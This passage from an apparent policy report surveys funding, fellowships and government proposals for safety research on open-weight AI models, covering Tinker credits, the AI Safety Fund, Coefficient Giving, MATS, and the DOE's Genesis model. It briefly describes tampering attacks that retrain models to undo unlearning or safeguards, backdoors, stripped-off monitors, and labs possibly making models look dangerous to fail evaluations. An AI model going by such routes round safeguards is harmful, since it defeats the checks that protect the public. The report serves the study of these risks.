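Researchers own their results, and Thinking Machines encourages them to publish. But they need the company's written approval before publishing anything that mentions the company or uses its services or materials, which would cover nearly any study run on Tinker. The terms set no deadline for the company's reply and don't limit its reasons for refusing. An institution could negotiate a separate agreement that overrides these terms, but a lone researcher probably has little bargaining power.

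The company also receives a permanent licence to use the results for any legal purpose, including training its own models. This gives it less of an advantage with published work, which researchers have to release under an open licence anyway. But the open-licence requirement covers anything a team discloses to a third party, so a team that wanted to show a hazardous dataset only to CAISI would apparently have to license it openly or negotiate an exception.

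### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. In October 2023 they and several philanthropic funders set up the AI Safety Fund, with more than $10 million for independent research. The four companies sell mainly closed models, although Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have also released open-weight models.

The first grants, in 2024, went only to researchers the fund had approached. According to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the fund supported only research on deployed versions of state-of-the-art, general-purpose models. That would probably have ruled out the filtering study, which trained small new models. It is also unclear whether a copy that researchers had tampered with would count as deployed.

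The fund then invited proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, it received more than 100 proposals and chose 11, which share over $5 million, an average of roughly $450,000 each. Open-weight models don't appear in any of the 11 titles, but some of the work could apply to them, such as SecureBio's tests of whether AI agents can perform tasks that might enable large-scale harm. Nemesys Insights is studying "human uplift", or how much AI adds to what people can do, which is close to marginal risk.

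The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund closed its last open call in January 2025 and reserves its remaining money for narrowly defined projects on urgent problems.

### Coefficient Giving's call

Coefficient Giving, a large American funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, expected to spend about $40 million over five months on technical safety research in 21 areas through its *Request for Proposals* (2025). Grants would typically be between $50,000 and $5 million and could pay for salaries, computing, data from human workers, a new university laboratory or a new organisation. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest and did not need a background in safety.

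The money could therefore cover nearly everything that Tinker credits cannot. However, the call is mainly about AI systems that pursue goals nobody gave them, which makes it a difficult fit for open-weight research. Open-weight developers have to worry both about models misbehaving on their own and about adversaries making them misbehave. Coefficient Giving explains in *TAIS RFP* (2025), its guide to the 21 areas, that it cares more about the first.

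The closest match is robust unlearning, which even someone with the model's weights cannot reverse. In the test the funder recommends, attackers retrain a model on some of the facts it should have forgotten, then ask it about others. If it answers correctly, the unlearning method had hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. The test assumes that attackers lack the specific facts they want to recover. In O'Brien and colleagues' test, attackers retrained models on the biology papers themselves, so a method could pass the funder's test and still fail this one.

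Two other areas suit open-weight models, and Coefficient Giving marked both as favourites, but not unlearning. One is backdoors, where the funder assumes an attacker has complete control of the weights. The other is making a single model safe without relying on external filters or monitors, which anyone running an open-weight model can remove.

### FAR.AI's grants

FAR.AI, the nonprofit that helped develop TamperBench, also gives grants to academics and independent researchers. It funds them from $12 million that Open Philanthropy provided. According to FAR.AI's *Grantmaking*, the nonprofit considers only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record, because it has limited capacity to evaluate applications. It plans to hold public calls for applications.

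Of the four grants listed, the one most clearly relevant to open-weight safety supports Ashwinee Panda of the University of Maryland, who is working on safeguards that resist several kinds of attack, including retraining. Wenbo Guo at UC Santa Barbara is building automated tests for threats during both training and use. Of the other two projects, one is about explaining the decisions of superhuman systems in games such as chess, and the other is about weaknesses that include poisoned training data.

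Nominations save work for a small staff, but they favour people established researchers already know. Someone who has spent years adapting open models to a neglected language might understand the models' failures very well but have nobody to nominate them.

| Programme | Total | Per project | Who could receive a grant | What it provides | Link to open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | Not announced | Up to $50,000 | Individuals and organisations, but not government staff | Tinker credits | Main subject |
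| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million | About $450,000 on average in the second round | Invited researchers, then open calls | Research grants | None in the titles of the second round |
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | About $40 million | Usually $50,000–$5 million | Open call, including newcomers | Money for salaries, computing and other costs | Unlearning, backdoors and built-in safeguards |
| FAR.AI | $12 million | Not listed | Nominated researchers | Research grants | One of four covers attacks by retraining |

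### Calls in late 2026

Several other funders invited applications that autumn, but on different subjects. Humanity AI (2026) announced $10 million for community projects run by American nonprofits in education, work and culture. Where a project relies on AI models, it gives priority to open-weight or open-source ones. The grants could produce evidence about the benefits of open models, though their purpose is to give communities more say over AI.

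Anthropic offered $5 million for benchmarks that test whether chatbots respond safely to people in a mental health crisis (Vota, 2026, *$5 Million to Test If AI Chatbots Fail Users in Crisis*). Researchers could presumably run such benchmarks on open-weight models too. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) set aside about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer, with most grants between $100,000 and $2 million. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offered money, computing and office space in San Francisco and Berlin, and preferred teams that would work there. The deadlines for both passed in October.

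Researchers who want to compare open models with closed ones can apply to OpenAI for research credits. OpenAI reviews applications every March, June, September and December, and the credits last a year. Safety researchers still have to follow the company's usage policies, so the credits do not provide a safe harbour.

### A developer that pays for research on its own product

A developer can steer research by choosing which questions to fund, even if it doesn't interfere in any study. Thinking Machines wants to release capable models openly, so it benefits from evidence that this can be safe. It already suspects that dangerous knowledge can be separated from general intelligence, and it is funding research into methods that depend on this. The credits also bring researchers to its platform. An earlier scheme, described in Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, gave grants starting at $5,000 to projects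 that used the service.

In its defence, Thinking Machines also asks for research that could embarrass it. Before releasing Inkling, the company trained versions that complied with harmful requests and tested them on biological, chemical and hacking tasks, among others. It also gave four outside organisations early access, and concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. A grantee studying worst-case risk could reach a different conclusion, and the company has invited evaluators to scrutinise its models. Anyone can also download Inkling and repeat a study without the company's permission.

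The company could refuse to approve an unfavourable paper, and other teams are unlikely to repeat a study they have never heard of. The approval clause also appears in the terms of its June grants, so it may be standard legal wording not written with safety research in mind. It is still a bad fit for research on the company's own models. The company is less likely to block a paper on a general method than one that finds Inkling dangerous. It could keep a short, fixed period to check papers for dangerous details and give up the right to refuse approval.

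Independent administration is another way to protect researchers from a funder's interests. The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, originally ran the AI Safety Fund for its corporate and philanthropic backers. When Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, took over the fund. The research is therefore less separate from the developers than before.

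### A few funders with similar views

Private money for AI safety comes mostly from Coefficient Giving. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates what each of 11 funders gave in 2025 and expects to give in 2026. By its figures, Coefficient Giving provided more than 70 percent of the 2025 total. The estimates are rough, and some money is counted twice because funders give to each other.

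The same names recur elsewhere. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI Safety Fund among FAR.AI's main supporters. The investor Jaan Tallinn finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and both he and Schmidt Sciences contributed to the AI Safety Fund. FAR.AI also distributes Coefficient Giving's money to other researchers, and it was one of the four outside testers of Inkling. None of this is improper, but a researcher whose idea does not appeal to this group has few other sources of funding.

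Coefficient Giving acknowledges that its 21 areas favour subjects its evaluators know and are not a list of the most important ones. Both it and Britain's Alignment Project concentrate on misalignment, so two of the larger sources of grants have given less attention to the deliberate misuse of open-weight models. This is reasonable if misalignment is the greater danger, but it leaves a gap if both funders have underestimated misuse.

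The best reply to concerns about concentrated funding is that the field would otherwise have had less money, not more varied sources of it. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* says that very few philanthropists took the risks of rapid AI progress seriously when the organisation began funding the field over a decade ago. Broad support for organisations can also fund work on subjects that a call for proposals omits. For example, Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports a grant of $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which measures how far open-weight models are behind closed ones.

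Money is becoming less of a constraint. Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It says staff time is now the main limit. It has responded partly by making larger grants, including $160 million for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution. It has also simplified approval, so that a typical grant needs only one person's agreement besides the main investigator's. This helped it approve $10 million for a mathematicians' institute 12 days after the first conversation. Fast decisions are valuable when a new open-weight model appears every few weeks, but they also depend more on each grantmaker's judgement.

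Open calls may suffer as a result. When Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance closed in January 2026, the funder moved some staff time towards finding projects itself, which may make it harder for a small team with an unfamiliar idea to get noticed.

New funders are reducing Coefficient Giving's share, which the *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates will fall to about 56 percent in 2026. Much of the change comes from Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and the OpenAI Foundation, which the bulletin expects to give about $250 million. The foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so its grants reduce reliance on one philanthropic funder but tie more of the field's funding to OpenAI's success.

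Manifund, a smaller platform, gives budgets to 22 people who can each fund projects on their own judgement. They have made 331 grants worth $5.1 million in total, including $20,000 for Inspect Evals, a collection of tests for AISI's Inspect framework. The average grant is about $15,000. That is enough for many tampering tests on a small existing model, but less than a third of what Thinking Machines offers in credits.

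## Training researchers, and the countries that have few of them

Grants and computing credits do little for a team that cannot find people to do the work. A serious study of one open-weight model may need an engineer to retrain it, someone to design the tests, a security specialist to contain hazardous experiments, and a biologist or an experienced hacker to judge whether the model's answers would work. It may also need a lawyer to interpret the licence and a social scientist to find out how people use the model and whom it harms.

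People can learn some of these skills quickly. Someone who has taken a graduate course in machine learning may need only a few months' practice with a good mentor to run tampering tests. Designing tests takes more experience. In the filtering study, for example, the team had to notice that some questions gave away their answers before it could trust its results. A short course can't turn an AI researcher into a virologist, so it is quicker to recruit a virologist and teach them about AI.

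### Three fellowships

A research fellowship pays someone to work on a project for a fixed period, usually with a mentor. The ERA fellowship in Cambridge, England, which supported Kyle O'Brien's work on the filtering study, is open to any adult. According to ERA's *About the Fellowship*, the program wants people from law, economics, policy and security as well as computing. Applicants write short essays, which take about two hours, and ERA interviews roughly the top 20 percent. Fellows work on technical safety, on governance, or on technical tools for governance, such as ways to verify a developer's claims about its models.

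MATS, an educational nonprofit, is larger, with 631 alumni, over 215 publications and more than 100 mentors, many of them from AI companies. Its fellows work mainly in Berkeley or London, with housing, meals and travel paid. It now has seven tracks, including systems security and biosecurity.

About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 round, and MATS made about 120 offers, or one for every 18 applicants. On the track for experimental research, a language model helped to grade the applications, and this formula decided whose applications reached the mentors:

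score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

MATS counted an applicant's research score in full if their experience closely matched the projects they wanted to join, and multiplied it by 0.6 if the match was distant. Someone with 80 on all three parts would therefore get 80 overall with a close match and 64 with a distant one. This helps mentors find people who can start quickly, but makes it harder for a biologist to move into AI research. The new biosecurity track may be an easier route for biologists.

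*Open Source AI Fellowship* describes a two-year post that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains a definition of open-source AI, runs with Duke University. The post is for research on policy and on what "open source" should mean for AI. The only fellow so far, Gabriel Toscano, has a background in software and public policy. Sponsors include Google, Amazon's cloud business and Mozilla. Britain's Meta-funded fellowship, by contrast, pays specialists to build government tools.

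| | ERA | MATS, winter 2027 | Open Source AI Fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 weeks | 12 weeks | Two years |
| Stipend | £10,000 | $19,200 | Not published |
| Computing | No budget listed | Up to $48,000 on technical tracks | No budget listed |
| Guidance | Mentor and research managers | Mentor and research manager | Mentor from the Initiative |
| Intake | Not published | About 120 in summer 2026 | One |
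| Extension | At least six months for top fellows | 6–12 months for over 80% of those who apply | None listed |

At the British public rate and an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound, $48,000 buys about 11,800 GPU-hours, which is too few for one training run of the size in the filtering study. But it would be enough for 300 long attacks on a finished model of that size, so a single technical fellow could afford a thorough set of tampering tests. Twelve weeks is a short time to design and run the tests and write up the results, so the extension is valuable.

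Neither ERA nor MATS has a track for open-weight models. Their fellows can study such models under headings like robustness or security if they and their mentors choose to. Of the three fellowships, only the Open Source Initiative's is specifically about open AI, and it does not involve testing models.

### What former fellows do next

MATS reports that 75 percent of the alumni who finished before 2026 now work in AI safety or security. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, by Christopher Clay, covers more than 600 current and former fellows from nine programmes and gives a preliminary figure of about 80 percent of alumni still in AI safety. About 11 percent had gone on to another fellowship. The share was 20 percent among ERA's fellows, so ERA may partly prepare people for other programmes.

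These figures do not show how many alumni would have entered the field anyway. Some might have, because fellowships choose people who are already talented and interested in AI safety. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) examined 17 programmes, including ERA and MATS. None had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part, and only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results.

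MATS, one of the more open programmes, published a survey with a 46 percent response rate, in which 30 percent of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters argues that people this motivated were the most likely to enter the field on their own. A later survey, from 2025, drew 123 replies, though MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer. When asked how the programme had helped, 32 people named research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. Much of the benefit may therefore come from helping employers recognise good researchers.

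A fellow who would not otherwise have entered the field still adds little if the employer would have hired someone equally good instead. Thomas-Walters found no programme that had published evidence on this.

A fairer test would compare applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed. The two groups should be about equally able, so a later difference between them is probably due to the programme:

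effect ≈ share of narrow admits in the field − share of near misses in the field

Suppose that 18 months later, 60 percent of the applicants who were narrowly admitted work in AI safety, compared with 50 percent of those who were narrowly rejected. The programme's estimated effect is then 10 percentage points, although it could truthfully advertise a 60 percent success rate. With 60 people in each group, however, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −8 to 28 points. With 600 in each, the range narrows to between 4 and 16. Thomas-Walters therefore suggests that programmes pool their records. They already have the application scores, and much of the information about applicants' later careers is public.

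Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the programme mainly aims to get people into the field sooner. In an earlier survey, 24 percent of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by at least a month, and 78 percent said their publication would "possibly" or "probably" not have happened without it. The second figure is weaker evidence than it sounds because it combines those two answers. *MATS alumni impact analysis* quotes one respondent as saying that Apollo Research, which now tests models for AI companies, would not exist without the programme.

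Others objected that a few outstanding fellows account for most of a programme's value, and that a study of borderline applicants would miss them. Thomas-Walters answered that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without a fellowship. His answer is plausible for getting a job, but less so for founding an organisation, where meeting the right colleague may matter more than ability. Kidd also opposed choosing fellows by lottery, because mentors are volunteers and want to pick whom they work with. A study of past applicants would avoid that problem.

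Thomas-Walters cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026. Żurek also finds that the field is short of senior mentors and experienced managers. If that is right, funding a few people able to supervise junior fellows would do more for open-weight research than funding another hundred fellows.

### Coefficient Giving's standing call

Coefficient Giving has closed its $40 million research call but accepts applications for training projects all year. Its *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* covers fellowships, courses, events, local groups, career advice and educational media. Individuals and organisations can apply, and the funder expects to make most decisions within three months. It says programmes on information security and on the governance of computing power may be neglected. Information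 security programmes would suit open-weight research well.

Past grants for this kind of work went to MATS, BlueDot's online courses and ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps around the world. Another grant paid for a 2023 workshop hosted by FAR.AI. Longterm Wiki's *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program* lists two grants worth $380,800 for a summer fellowship where students do their own research on AI and other existential risks.

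The call uses "capacity" in a narrower sense than this subject requires. It mainly aims to increase and support the people working on AI risks, and is unlikely to fund a laboratory's general research. A university could get money to train students in tampering tests, but would probably need other funding for the processors and salaries to continue the work afterwards.

In 2026, Coefficient Giving awarded $13.1 million to 28 organisations, from 474 applications, in a separate call for organisations that help people into high-impact careers. It estimated the average social return at roughly 5,500 times the money spent, but described such estimates as early and uncertain. It said that applicants differed widely in how they tracked results and that it might help to set common standards. A funder of this size could require programmes to keep records on near misses.

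### Open-source AI in India

Fellowships in Cambridge and Berkeley reach only a few people from countries with little computing power or few AI specialists. Researchers in those countries can seldom study the inner workings of a closed model, so open-weight models, which they can also adapt, are often the only capable ones they can inspect. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, gives the examples of Masakhane in Africa and AI4Bharat in India, which work on languages that large developers neglect.

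In February 2026, Gupta, Jain and colleagues examined what stops Indian organisations from using open-source models more in *Advancing Open Source AI in India*. Germany's development ministry funded the project, and India's IndiaAI Mission and the industry association Nasscom took part. The researchers interviewed officials, developers, campaigners and academics, so the brief mainly reflects their experiences rather than measurements of how common each problem is.

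Access to computing power is one barrier, because a few large companies and leading universities have most of it. People working on regional languages find it especially hard to get. Yet according to a footnote, demand for the government's computing scheme is below supply. This could be because potential users have not heard of the scheme or lack the staff to use it, in which case adding processors alone would not help.

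Data are another barrier. Participants said that copyright limits what developers can release more often than privacy does. Even datasets that anyone may download can be unusable if nobody has recorded where the material came from or how people labelled it. Volunteers also leave projects and take their knowledge with them, and small organisations struggle to pay for engineers and maintenance. Licences add uncertainty because one system can combine code, data and weights released under conflicting terms.

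In their brief, Gupta and colleagues recommend giving open projects preference when the government allocates computing time, and creating long-term grants to maintain useful models and datasets. They say publicly funded AI should meet a minimum standard of openness, including documentation and the data used for testing. They suggest that government buyers could give open systems extra points, but oppose requiring buyers to always choose them. They also want departments to accept a pilot or an outside audit instead of proof that a supplier has already run a large system, because small teams rarely have such proof.

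The brief's safety proposals are mostly for the government, which could pay people who find security flaws, offer voluntary certification for qualities such as robustness, and apply extra oversight in sensitive areas such as health and finance. India's AI Safety Institute could write guidance on what publicly funded developers must disclose. According to the brief, misuse of open models has not yet appeared at scale in India. That is a reason against heavy rules now, but somebody has to keep monitoring for misuse, and none of the brief's main recommendations would create a permanent team to do so.

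### The UN's $3 billion target

In September 2024, UN members asked Secretary-General António Guterres for ways to finance AI capacity in many countries through voluntary contributions. The resulting report, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*, appeared in July 2025. According to the report, countries need computing power, data, models, skills and a national strategy. In 2024, 59 percent of UN members and 84 percent of the least developed countries had no AI strategy.

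The report sorts countries into five tiers, from those with almost no AI capacity to those that develop leading models. Countries in the lowest tier need a "minimum irreducible capacity" in computing, data, skills and the ability to reuse existing models. Open models provide that last ability cheaply. Private investors expect poor returns in these countries, so the report suggests funding the capacity from government revenue, aid and philanthropy. It also suggests incentives for graduates to stay, because a country may otherwise pay to train researchers who then leave.

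In New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres asked for $3 billion for a Global Fund on AI, according to UN News (2026). UN India's *India AI Impact Summit* says the fund would pay for skills, data, affordable computing and "inclusive ecosystems". Divided equally among 100 countries, $3 billion would give each $30 million, which is a large sum for one testing team but a small one for a whole country's computing, data and training.

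Progress has been slow. The UN's tracker, *Objective 5.9*, marks the first milestone as completed, but that milestone was only to submit the report. In July 2026 Guterres was still promising to present recommendations for the fund, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. By then more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a UN-supported network to share expertise.

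Participants at a summit in Barbados on 23 November urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, and proposed regional pools of processors for countries to share. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports these appeals but no pledges towards the $3 billion. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), so his successor will have to take up the search for donors.

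### Adapting models before building them

Countries with more money have to decide whether to train a national model. The Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026) advises "middle powers", meaning countries with strong technology sectors that cannot match the United States or China, against training one from scratch. The institute argues that a leading model costs billions of dollars and that a government's version would fall behind within months. The country would still depend on foreign chips and cloud services.

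The institute recommends that these countries adapt existing open models, for instance by training a smaller model for the local language. Ukraine is doing this with Google's Gemma, and Singapore's SEA-LION project has built a large collection of text in South-East Asian languages. The institute considers the people who learn to make the model more important than the model itself. It also recommends fellowships, secondments to working teams, public computing power, and at least one laboratory or consortium to keep the expertise together for years.

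This is a good argument against trying to match the leading companies, but a weaker one against training small, fully open models for research, which can cost far less and come with their training data. One compromise is to adapt a fully open model such as Olmo, though it may be less capable than the best open-weight models.

Adapting a model also creates safety work, because the adapted model can refuse fewer harmful requests and can keep flaws from the original. The Tony Blair Institute acknowledges that countries could become dependent on Chinese or American models and the systems around them. A government that follows the institute's advice therefore needs people who can test a model before and after adaptation, in the languages its citizens speak.

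### How much of this pays for research on risks

ERA and MATS pay for research on risks, but mostly in rich countries, and neither reserves a set share for open-weight models. The proposals for India, the UN fund and the middle powers are mainly about getting people to build and use AI. The Tony Blair Institute proposes shared tests for particular industries and competitions to find flaws in critical software, but these are a small part of a plan for economic growth and better public services.

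Money for adopting AI can still support research on its risks. Engineers can learn both to adapt a model for farmers and to run tampering tests, and they can use the same processors for both. But a ministry that wants a working product has little reason to pay for the tests unless the project requires them. The benefits of adoption may be urgent in poorer countries, and it would be unreasonable to make a clinic wait for its translation tool until the country has its own testing institute.

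In 2026 Coefficient Giving offered $10–30 million for work on how advanced AI will affect health and wellbeing, particularly its risks and benefits in low- and middle-income countries. According to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026), the call covered research, policy and training, but not new AI tools or models. A team could have proposed a study of how open models fail in local hospitals, for example. Applications closed in August.

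Experts at a workshop in December 2024 asked for more of this kind of support. In a statement published by the Center for Data Innovation, they said that governments should treat the safety of open-source AI as a critical area for international cooperation. They also called for resources for underrepresented regions, places in safety forums for countries without a safety institute, and conferences in countries where researchers can easily get visas.

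One percent of the UN fund's target is $30 million. At MATS's rates, that would cover stipends and full computing budgets for about 450 technical fellows, but not housing or staff. Finding mentors for them would be harder, especially mentors who know both the models and the countries where people will use them.

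## Proposals that tie public support to safer open releases

Grants, computing time and fellowships mostly help people study models that developers have already released. A government could also use its support to influence what developers release. The US Department of Energy (DOE) is already building an open-weight model for scientists. Hedlin wants the government to promise payment for American open-weight models that are both capable and safe. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes giving AI companies legal protection in return for releases. *Beyond the Binary* (2025), from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes matching a model's openness to the evidence that it is safe.

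| Design | Who pays | What for | Safety condition | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Open Models Initiative | Arcee AI provides computing, DOE laboratories provide data and staff time | Open-weight models for science | No misuse test announced | DOE scientists, for scientific quality |
| Hedlin's advance market commitment | The US government, on delivery | Leading American open-weight models | Objective criteria set in advance | The government |
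| Manhattan Institute's trade | Nobody directly, but the government relaxes antitrust law | Open-weight releases on a schedule | A pass in a risk evaluation | Independent evaluators |
| *Beyond the Binary* | Developers, funders and governments | Safeguards, tests and public preparedness | Evidence of safety at each level of openness | Safety institutes and specialists |

### An open model for the national laboratories

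The Department of Energy leads the Genesis Mission, which began with an executive order in November 2025 and aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade. In August 2026 the department added the Genesis Open Models Initiative, through which it asked companies, universities and laboratories for open-weight models, scientific data for pretraining, and help retraining models for particular fields (Department of Energy, 2026).

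The first model is Genesis-Science-1 (GS1), from the American open-weight developer Arcee AI. *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) says the model will have about a trillion parameters and that the company planned to release it before the end of the year. GS1 is meant to run long scientific computing tasks, such as repairing old code or restarting a simulation that failed halfway, and to keep a record that another researcher can inspect.

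According to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026), the company will secure the computing power and train, evaluate and release the model. DOE scientists will supply data, choose the tasks, design evaluations and judge the results. The launch announcements do not include a budget. The wider Genesis Mission has attracted $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits from contributors including Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Wilkinson's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (2026).

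The initiative's website lists five reviews that anyone offering data or tests must pass: scientific fit, rights and handling, readiness of experts and evaluations, technical integration, and final selection (Department of Energy, 2026). None of these reviews covers whether the finished model could help somebody make a weapon or attack a computer network. DOE does review its laboratories' own material before it enters the programme, which may keep some sensitive data out.

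GS1 will come with a control system that runs its tools in isolated environments and records what the model does. People will approve decisions that affect safety, security, publication or the use of resources. This should protect the Department of Energy's machines, but anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the control system. The department's *About Genesis-Science-1* acknowledges that models with open weights still need evaluations and controls, and makes the institution using the model responsible for them.

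DOE has people who could test for misuse. Its *ModCon Townhall 040326 Slides* (2026) list a model safety and security team with members at two national laboratories, and its *Models Team Fact Sheet* describes open tools for testing each model's safety. But the launch documents do not require GS1 to pass any such test before release. An outside team could offer one, since the website invites contributors to submit evaluations. Misuse testing will matter more if DOE extends the work to biology, which is on its list of fields but not among GS1's initial ones.

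GS1 could be useful to risk researchers because it is much larger than the fully open models from OMAI. The planned release includes weights, a technical report and demonstrations, but DOE does not list the training data. Just loading the model would take at least 25 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

### Paying only for models that pass

Hedlin proposes an advance market commitment, a promise to pay for a product that does not exist yet if someone makes it to a set standard. The government would publish objective criteria, including for performance and safety, and pay a fixed sum to American labs whose open-weight models met them. It would pay on delivery and take no shares in the labs, which is meant to preserve competition and limit conflicts of interest. Hedlin thinks the commitment has to be worth tens of billions of dollars.

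The money is meant to help open-weight labs raise capital. Some report difficulty doing so because investors doubt that a company can earn much from weights it gives away. If the government promised the money, a lab could show investors a likely source of income before it had built anything.

Suppose a model costs $2 billion to develop and would earn $1 billion from hosting and support. Without public money the lab would lose $1 billion, so it does not build the model. Then the government promises $2 billion for a model that meets its criteria. The lab can also spend an extra $200 million on safeguards. Its expected profit is

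expected profit = other income + (chance of passing × payment) − costs

and the decision about safeguards depends on the quality of the safety test:

| | Chance of passing | Expected payment | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding test, with safeguards | 70% | $1.4 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Demanding test, without safeguards | 10% | $0.2 billion | −$0.8 billion |
| Weak test, with safeguards | 70% | $1.4 billion | $0.2 billion |
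| Weak test, without safeguards | 65% | $1.3 billion | $0.3 billion |

The lab makes money under the demanding test only if it pays for the safeguards. If the test is weak, the lab makes $100 million more by skipping them and the government still expects to pay $1.3 billion, so the commitment becomes an ordinary subsidy for open-weight models.

The example assumes that the lab releases the model even if it fails, because releasing it earns the other $1 billion. To prevent this, the government would have to make labs agree in advance not to release a model that failed. It would also have to test models before their weights were public, because withholding a payment does not undo a release.

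A fund of $20 billion, about the least that "tens of billions" can mean, would pay for ten such models. One percent would be $200 million, ten times the annual budget that the House bill would authorise for CAISI. It would make sense to pay for the tests before spending the rest.

Hedlin also suggests that agencies needing to host or adapt their own models should prefer secure American open-weight ones when they buy. Hedlin adds that companies with closed models should consider selling distillation rights, which would let open-weight labs train on the closed models' outputs. Distillation could help a lab meet the performance criteria, but it could also pass on dangerous abilities unless somebody filtered the outputs.

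### Antitrust protection in return for releases

Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, writing for the Manhattan Institute, want to offer a legal benefit instead of money. American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal, and weigh the benefits of most others against the harm, as Lawfare explains. Two labs that want to test each other's unreleased models therefore cannot be certain how a court would rule. Felstead (2025) argues that this uncertainty may deter labs from testing jointly and sharing information, even when doing so would clearly make AI safer.

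The leading labs have asked Congress for protection so that they can cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation of their models by Chinese companies. Under the proposed trade, a lab that claimed the protection would have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. (The authors call the protection a "safe harbor", but it has nothing to do with the research safe harbours that protect people who test models.)

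The proposal emphasizes a schedule because American companies now release open-weight models irregularly. Businesses cannot plan around releases that may never come, so they build on Qwen or DeepSeek. Regular releases would also keep prices low, since any company with servers can host an open-weight model and compete for customers.

The trade would give labs a reason to fail their evaluations, unlike Hedlin's $2 billion payment, which would reward them for passing. The leading labs keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation, so some might be happy to fail. A lab that kept its antitrust protection after failing could cooperate with its rivals without ever publishing anything. The rules would have to withdraw the protection from labs that failed repeatedly, and evaluators would have to watch for models that developers had made to look dangerous.

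The antitrust exemption may also be worth less than assumed. In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether safety cooperation needed an exemption, or whether existing law could already tell genuine cooperation from collusion. If it can, labs have little reason to give away models in exchange for an exemption. In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, however, Schnabel and Crane (2026) think the legal uncertainty is real and support a bill to reduce it.

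A broader exemption would appeal more to the labs, but it would also be easier to abuse. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, large AI companies sought a broad exemption that would let them slow development together, and the administration described this as an attempt to dig a moat against competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The Manhattan Institute proposes a narrower trade and argues that the releases themselves would help competition by giving smaller companies good American models to build on.

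### Openness in steps

Under *Beyond the Binary*'s plan, most models could remain free to download. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, its developer would give the weights only to vetted researchers, much as UK Biobank does with medical data. Other people could experiment in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they can use a model without obtaining its weights. *Beyond the Binary* acknowledges that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these levels of access.

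Under these proposals, public and philanthropic funders would pay for safeguards that still work after people modify a model, and for research into which parts of a release create the most risk. Publishing training data helps researchers repeat an experiment, but according to the proposals, it can also make a model easier to retrain for harm. If so, fully open models such as OMAI's carry an extra risk that somebody should measure. So far the argument is mostly theoretical.

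Under this proposal, safety institutes would set the risk thresholds and publish their testing methods. Developers would write safety cases, in which they make a precise claim about a model's safety, supply evidence, and argue step by step from the evidence to the claim. Evaluators could then challenge individual steps. Specialists in chemistry, biology and infrastructure would work with the institutes continuously, as scientific advisers already do at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

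Public bodies would prepare for misuse that other measures fail to prevent. They would set up teams to detect and respond to AI-enabled attacks, collect incident reports, and rehearse emergencies that combine cyberattacks with biological threats. They would also tighten control of sensitive biological databases and laboratory equipment. These measures are useful even without agreement on the thresholds.

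Each developer currently applies its own standard for assessing risk. In 2025, Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Within weeks, DeepSeek's updated R1, an open-weight model, had a higher overall score than Claude Opus 4 on a set of general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not match Anthropic's risk tests, so the scores do not show that R1 was equally dangerous. A public funder would need to apply the same risk test to both models to compare them.

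### Whether a test can certify a model

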